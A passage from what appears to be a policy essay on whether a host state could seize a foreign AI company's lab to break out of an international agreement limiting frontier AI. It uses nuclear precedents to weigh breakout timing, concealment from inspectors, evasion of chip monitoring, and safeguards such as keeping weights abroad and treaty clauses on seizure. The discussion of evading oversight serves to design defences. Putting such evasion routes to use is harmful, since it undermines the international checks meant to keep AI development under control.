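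Later programmes fit the same argument. Britain's took nearly six years to test a bomb, about twice as long as the Manhattan Project, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had a detailed American design from its spies and still needed four years after the war. Both programmes should have been much faster than the Manhattan Project if written information were enough to build a bomb.

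Those delays could have another explanation, because a bomb programme needs far more than designers. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions able to run a large construction project. A country that took six years may have been waiting for plutonium. The American dye industry is less ambiguous evidence, since Du Pont had the patents and plenty of money but still sought German chemists.

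MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if bomb design stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, the world would in a limited sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. They think a ban on nuclear tests could also have this effect. The closest equivalent in AI is a ban on large training runs. Under a strict restraint agreement, the lab's researchers would spend their time on permitted work and slowly lose their feel for how a large run behaves. A host state that seized the lab five years into the agreement would get much less from the staff than one that seized it in the first month.

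Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than in bomb design. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and they often change employers, taking their skills with them. A small experiment may take only hours, so a newcomer can learn from mistakes much faster than a weapons designer who waits months for a test. Code also conveys more than a written description, since the new owner can run it even if nobody there fully understands it.

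Rivals have caught up quickly. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other labs followed within months, some using much less computing power. But these teams already had experienced researchers. A host state with no AI programme would have none, so the lab's staff would be worth more to it than to China.

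The staff could easily write down some of what they know. A researcher may remember a model's size, the mix of data used to train it and which expensive experiments failed. The host could collect much of this in a few weeks of interviews, although it would have to trust the answers. Knowing which experiments to skip would be especially useful to a team with only 2,000 chips.

### What the host could get without the lab

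Every state can already download capable models, because some developers publish their weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the gap at about three months. Its list of publications, *Open-weight models*, included no newer general estimate as of late November 2026.

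Other measurements show a larger gap. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. That summer, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, had found a gap of four to seven months on similar tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

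Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks behind the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue.

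On these figures, a stolen copy of the parent's best model would put the host four to ten months ahead of the best free models. A year-old copy on a local server might be no better than a free model. A restraint agreement could change this if it stopped companies from publishing better weights. Free models would then stop improving, and a stolen copy would keep its lead for as long as the agreement held.

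The host could also gain some of a closed model's ability without its weights, by paying for access and training a smaller model on its answers. Epoch AI thinks this can reduce the computing power needed several times over. It also takes little data: about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1. But the smaller model loses some of the original's ability, and the owner can limit who uses its best models.

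The host could also try to hire the lab's researchers, which makes seizure less attractive. Those happy to work for the host state would probably accept a good offer. Seizure would add the people who had turned the offer down, and they are the least likely to do good work under compulsion. It would also add 2,000 chips that the host could have bought before the agreement limited sales. Apart from any weights on the lab's servers, the main gain would be speed, because the host would get a complete team in one day instead of hiring one over a year or more.

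### If AI does more of the research

This assumes that people do most of the research, which is already changing. AI systems that can write code and run experiments would let a small team do the work of a large one, so the host might need only a few dozen of the 400. Barnett argues that restrictions aimed at human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. Inspectors could then interview every former lab employee and still miss a secret project run by ten people and many AI agents.

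However, that would help any state with enough chips and a capable model, including one that had never hosted a foreign lab. A seized lab's staff would give the host state less of an advantage than they would now.

The seized lab would also compete with a parent that still had its best models and far more chips to run them on. Epoch AI says frontier companies can use their models to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 it thought these gains were noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The host's researchers would have to use open-weight models instead, and running them as AI assistants would leave fewer chips for experiments.

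Losing the parent's models would probably hurt the lab in the test case more than automation would help it, because its best weights are in the home state. The gain from seizing such a lab should therefore shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

The host could gain much more if the lab had kept a local copy of a model that could do AI research. Barnett warns that such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress without a large new training run. The host could run it on the 2,000 chips to search for the improvements assumed in the table, although the same chips would also have to run the experiments to test them. That copy could be worth more to the host than most of the 400 people in the building.

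## Whether seizure would work as a breakout

A host state that seized the lab in the test case would get a skilled team, 2,000 chips and whatever files were on site. It might then need most of a year to match a good open-weight model. A breakout succeeds only if the host finishes before other governments stop it, so the lab's value for a breakout depends on what those governments notice and how fast they act. American officials and scientists studied the same problem for atomic plants in 1946.

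### Lilienthal's answer in 1946

Early that year Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), called for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, large reactors and separation plants. Nations could still do safer work themselves, such as running small research reactors on material leased from the Authority.

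Lilienthal's group accepted that a country could seize the plants on its soil, and wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". Rather than rely on guards, the group tried to make seizure pointless. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles so that if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. It would also keep stockpiles small and, where possible, mix the material with something that made it unsuitable for bombs.

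This argument depends on three premises: a seizure would be visible, other nations would hold comparable plants, and the seizing nation would need a long time to make weapons. Lilienthal's group thought a seizure would be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal" and estimated that making enough weapons to affect a war would take a year or more.

The group also considered secret programmes. In its chapter on the Authority's functions, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that it is much easier to spot an operation that should not exist at all than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended. Lilienthal's group also thought the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to hide.

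The balance would have taken years to arrive. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* notes in its chapter on the transition that the United States would keep plants on its own soil throughout, and so would be well placed if the plan broke down. This reassured Americans but gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the plan. Lilienthal's group also expected the American lead to shrink over five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so estimates of how long a rival will need deserve some suspicion.

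### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch thought a warning was not enough. In June 1946 he proposed fixed penalties for a list of offences that included seizing any plant the Authority owned or had licensed. He also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator.

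Baruch's list is the closest precedent for a rule against seizing a foreign-owned AI lab, because it covered licensed plants. Governments never put the list into effect. The Soviet Union expected other countries to outvote it, and objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council.

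Acheson thought the penalties added nothing, because only a war could punish a great power and a treaty could not make anyone fight one. That argument is good for the Soviet Union but weaker for Singapore or Switzerland. A smaller host state depends on trade and imported chips, so the home state and its allies could hurt it badly without using force.

### Why Urenco is hard to take over

Urenco enriches uranium at plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Since 1993 it has concentrated plant design in Britain, the manufacture of centrifuges (the machines that do the enriching) in the Netherlands, and research in Germany. The expert group that advised the IAEA in 2005 thought that this division of expertise, combined with strong oversight and inspections, could make a breakout by one country "extremely difficult".

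Any of the three governments may leave Urenco's founding treaty on a year's notice. It could then set up a national company and keep running the plant on its soil, but according to the IAEA group, it would have trouble making centrifuges for new capacity and restarting research.

Splitting the work therefore limits the expansion of a seized plant more than its use. The 2005 IAEA group estimated that an existing enrichment plant could produce enough uranium for one bomb in as little as a few months. Lilienthal's group had allowed a year or more, but for making weapons in quantity. Better technology had shortened the warning time, and the IAEA group could only hope that the warning would come within the three months it thought other countries needed to respond.

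An AI company that keeps its main cluster in the home state is better protected than Urenco, because the parent can cut off a seized lab's access to the cluster by closing its accounts. But splitting up the work does little to stop one person from leaving with the right documents. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project, took designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme.

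The IAEA group also noted that a lawful plant can hide an unlawful one, because both need the same purchases and know-how. A foreign AI lab could similarly give a host state an innocent reason to import chips and recruit specialists. To discourage breakout, the group suggested that host states could give up their right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept inspections even after leaving, or promise to return the equipment. A promise of return would be much less effective for AI, because a host that returns a model file can keep a copy.

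### Would other governments notice?

If the host seizes the lab openly, the parent company will know within minutes. Exit bans take a little longer to become known, as they did with Manus's founders. A secret order to a willing manager, backed by a legal duty of silence such as China's, may stay hidden for much longer.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows that a state can prepare to misuse foreign-supplied material without giving any signal. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly began a crash programme to make a bomb from French and Soviet reactor fuel that IAEA inspectors were monitoring. The inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it in place. Bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995, after the official who had run its weapons programmes defected.

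Lilienthal's point about forbidden operations carries over well to AI. Under the strict draft by Scher and colleagues, any training run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation unless the treaty's technical body has made an exception for it, so inspectors do not have to work out its purpose. Under a looser agreement that let foreign labs continue frontier work, inspectors would have to judge whether a lawful lab was secretly serving its host. A strict agreement therefore makes misuse easier to detect, in addition to lowering the lab's value to the host.

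Inspectors can rely less on a site's size to detect AI chips than they could with uranium. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. The 160,000 chips needed to train a model like Grok 4 in 90 days would draw about 220 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. The lab's 2,000 chips would draw about 3 megawatts, which is easy to overlook. Inspectors would know about them only because the draft requires the host to declare them and accept continuous on-site monitoring. Sixteen unmonitored chips running a copied model would be very hard to detect.

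### Would the others have equal means?

Other governments would start from a stronger position than Lilienthal's plan required. The parent company would still have its main cluster, its best models and most of its staff, so a small host state that seized one lab would remain far behind the home state. If China seized a lab, it would add little to what Chinese companies could already do.

Whether this is reassuring depends on which danger one fears. Lilienthal's group wanted to prevent any nation from gaining a decisive military lead, and equal plants in other countries would serve that purpose because those countries could build bombs too. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, a home state that responded to a breakout by restarting its own frontier training would add to the danger.

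Their draft therefore relies on stopping the violator. They admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project elsewhere against that of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government in that position might well restart its own programme on hearing of a seizure, so seizing even a mediocre lab could destroy the agreement.

### How long would it take?

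Whether the lab makes a difference depends on three lengths of time. Let W be the time the host needs with the lab, N the time it would need without it, and R the time other governments take to stop it. The lab decides the outcome only if

W < R < N.

If R is shorter than W, the breakout fails even with the lab. If R is longer than N, the host would have succeeded without it, but later.

Suppose W is 11 months, the earlier estimate for matching a good open-weight model from January 2026, and recruiting a similar team would take another year, making N 23 months. If governments act within three months, seizing the lab achieves nothing. If they take 18 months, the breakout succeeds only with the lab.

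Other countries might also never act effectively. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in October 2006. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions and UN resolutions did not stop it. If other countries responded that weakly, the host would succeed with or without the lab, and seizing it would only save a year.

The 11-month estimate is for an existing level of capability, not for superintelligence. If the host's goal were several years away, W and N would both be much larger, and a one-year head start would matter less. Other governments would also have more chances to intervene.

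Both times depend on how many chips exist. Scher and colleagues considered the harsher option of decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, and a captured team would have almost no chips to use until then. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring so that people could keep using today's AI, but this leaves the shorter breakout time in place.

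The premise that other governments will have a long warning holds for training a new frontier model but not for copying an existing one. A host that finds a complete model on the lab's servers can use it the same week. If the host wants to adapt the model, the draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, but the lab's 2,000 chips could pass that limit in about a day and a half.

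### What the AI proposals provide

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the treaty's governing council approves, or make them permanently unusable. The withdrawal article does not mention researchers. A host that had kept a foreign lab's staff could still keep all of them after withdrawing, and it would no longer have to let foreign inspectors interview them.

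The draft sets short deadlines for handling complaints against a member state. A government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders an inspection, the inspectors must have access within 24 hours. Members can respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The draft also allows Protective Actions against states that have left.

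A state may take such action if there is credible evidence that another is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The draft assumes that unauthorised AI development above its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, but it makes no such assumption about seizing a lab. Its articles on research, inspection, response and withdrawal do not cover a host state seizing a foreign company's lab. A government could seize the lab, keep the staff on permitted medical research, and remain in compliance while it prepared to breach the agreement.

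The draft does give inspectors some useful ways to watch the staff. Inspectors can interview former frontier researchers, check where those researchers work, and place permanent auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers have a right to asylum, and governments may not restrict their movement in retaliation. An exit ban on a researcher who reported a secret project would break the agreement, but these protections don't cover colleagues who said nothing. A researcher's own government may also have officials watch her interviews with inspectors, which is supposed to prevent misconduct. If the host state was holding its own citizens at the lab, its officials could watch them speak to inspectors.

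The council has the kind of veto that Baruch opposed. Its first members are the United States and China, and both must agree to any inspection of a suspected site. China could block an inspection of Microsoft's lab in Beijing, but Britain could not block one of Google DeepMind unless it joined the council. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries collect their own intelligence, and by not requiring the council's approval before a Protective Action.

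Scher and colleagues also mention a use for a host state's power to seize. Countries could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's government left the agreement. The draft does not adopt the idea, which would work only if the third country did not want the infrastructure for itself.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months for leaving an agreement. This is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips to match the leaders and is building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead.

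Finke discusses withdrawal in terms of a rival that gains chips, but not one that gains a team, and sets aside what to do when other members consider a withdrawal illegitimate. A short notice period would suit a host state that had seized a lab, because the building, chips and staff would be ready when the period ended. Under Scher and colleagues' longer period, the chips would be gone by the end and the host would have only the staff.

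The two proposals also differ on enforcement. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, so governments comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. That may be a weak deterrent, since a government that expects AI to make it rich and powerful may stop caring whether others will trade with it.

Both proposals understandably concentrate on chips, which inspectors can count, but a host state that seized a foreign lab would do so mainly to get its staff.

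### The host's choice

The host state has other ways to get some of what the lab contains, and most of them attract less attention.

| Route | What the host gains | Warning to others | Main cost to the host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open seizure | The whole team at once, the chips and the files on site | Immediate | Retaliation and loss of the parent's cluster |
| Secret order | Files, and use of the parent's systems | Possibly none for months | The parent cuts off the lab when it finds out |
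| Hiring | The researchers who are willing to come | Little, if it is gradual | High salaries and a year or more of waiting |
| Free models | Models roughly four to ten months behind the best | None | Few costs, but an agreement might stop new releases |

For a rich, open country, seizure looks like a bad choice. China's export block pushed the Dutch minister to suspend his order on Nexperia. The home state of an AI lab's owner could similarly stop selling chips, which a breakout needs more than anything else. Other foreign companies would reconsider their own labs in the country. In return, the host would get perhaps a year's head start and a team that included many people who did not want to be there.

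A government with a weaker economy and fewer foreign companies would have less to lose, but it would also be less likely to host such a lab. The main exception is a country already under heavy sanctions, as Russia was when it took over Danone's business. But a parent company would probably have moved its researchers out of such a country, as many Western technology companies did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

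Seizure makes more sense when the host is running out of less drastic options. If relations worsen and the parent decides to transfer its best people abroad, a host that had hoped to recruit them over several years has only a few weeks. It may seize the lab only because the lab is about to disappear. China's treatment of Manus fits this pattern, since China imposed the exit bans after the team had moved to Singapore and Meta had bought the company.

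Moving staff out is a sensible precaution for the parent company, but it could provoke the seizure it is meant to prevent. A company would do better to move people gradually in quiet times, when each departure looks like an ordinary transfer, than to evacuate the lab in a crisis.

A host could also seize the lab defensively. If the home state were about to leave the agreement, the host might fear that the lab would help that state build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' draft obliges the host to stop forbidden work by anyone in its jurisdiction, so the agreement could require it to close the lab. To outsiders, an enforcement raid and a breakout would look much the same on the first day.

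### Keeping the weights out of the host state

A parent company can store its best weights only in the home state, let the lab use them remotely, and require someone in the home state to approve any copy. Lilienthal's group similarly wanted stocks of uranium and plutonium kept small and in forms that a seizing nation could not quickly turn into bombs.

This would be easy for much of the lab's work, since the researchers in the test case already log in to a distant cluster. It would be harder for researchers who study or modify a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and would have to move to the home state or switch to other work. Talented people may also leave if the parent company does not trust the lab.

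Keeping the weights abroad still leaves the lab's researchers in the host state, and they would take their knowledge of which methods worked into any national project. It is probably still the most worthwhile of the four safeguards, because the host could use copied weights sooner and with less warning than anything else it could take from the lab.

### Access that the parent can revoke

The parent can easily close accounts once it knows that something is wrong, but a secret order is designed to keep it from knowing. The company could make access expire every day unless a person outside the host state renewed it, and could check for computing time that no known project explained. Both measures would slow down honest researchers, and a careful insider could disguise work for the state as an ordinary experiment. But the measures would still limit how much the host could do before somebody became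 suspicious.

Governments could apply the same idea to the chips in the building. Scher and colleagues' draft allows mechanisms that would let the treaty's council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that the host was complying. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters. A host that expelled the inspectors would then have 2,000 chips it could not use.

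The host has good reason to refuse, because whoever controls the switch could also use it in a trade dispute or lose control of it to a hacker, and the same chips may run services that hospitals and banks depend on. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site for now.

### A treaty clause on seizure

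An agreement could require a government taking control of a lab that has worked on frontier AI to notify the other members at once, admit inspectors within a day and shut down the lab's large clusters until the inspectors are satisfied. Failing to do this would count as a breach. The clause should also cover general exit bans on staff, because a host could otherwise keep them in the country without taking over the company.

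A treaty clause that named seizure would not deter a state already willing to build forbidden AI, but it could shorten R, the time other governments take to respond. Without the clause, they might spend weeks arguing over whether a nationalisation concerned them. The law of treaties already lets a country specially affected by a serious breach suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and the clause would make it easier for the home state to use that right.

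The clause would burden ordinary government. States take over companies for many reasons, as Britain did with a failing mortgage bank and a steelworks, and a host would not want foreign inspectors every time it intervened in a technology firm. Companies might also invoke the clause to resist regulation, claiming that the regulation was a seizure. It would help to limit the clause to labs with declared frontier work and to exempt closing a lab without reassigning its staff.

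A secret order would not trigger the clause unless someone reported it. The agreement could give whistleblower protection to managers who told inspectors about one, but this would conflict with the secrecy laws of several likely members. Even with protection, a manager with family in the host state might reasonably stay silent.

### Spreading the facilities

Lilienthal's group would have placed similar plants in many countries. Copying this for AI would mean building large clusters in host states that lack them, which would give each state much more to seize. Urenco is a better model because it spreads functions across countries instead of duplicating them. An AI company could keep its cluster in one country and divide the people who know how to run large training jobs among several others, so that no single lab had a complete team.

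Splitting up the people who train a large model would be inefficient, because training takes constant coordination and some of the skill exists only in teams that work closely together. The company would bear that inefficiency every day to guard against a seizure that may never happen, so it probably wouldn't split them up unless the agreement required it.

A more serious difficulty is that every measure that makes the lab useless to the host also strengthens the home state. If the weights, the cluster and the switches are all in the United States, the other members have to trust the United States not to break out itself. The Soviet Union raised much the same objection in 1946. The IAEA group noticed a milder version of the problem in Eurodif, an enrichment company in which several countries invested while France kept the technology and ran the plant. The arrangement was safe from misuse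 by the other partners, but the group thought it would appeal mainly to countries that did not want the technology.

A host state that agreed to these safeguards could reasonably ask to send its own inspectors to the parent's main cluster. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the inspectors who approve large training runs represent only the United States and China.
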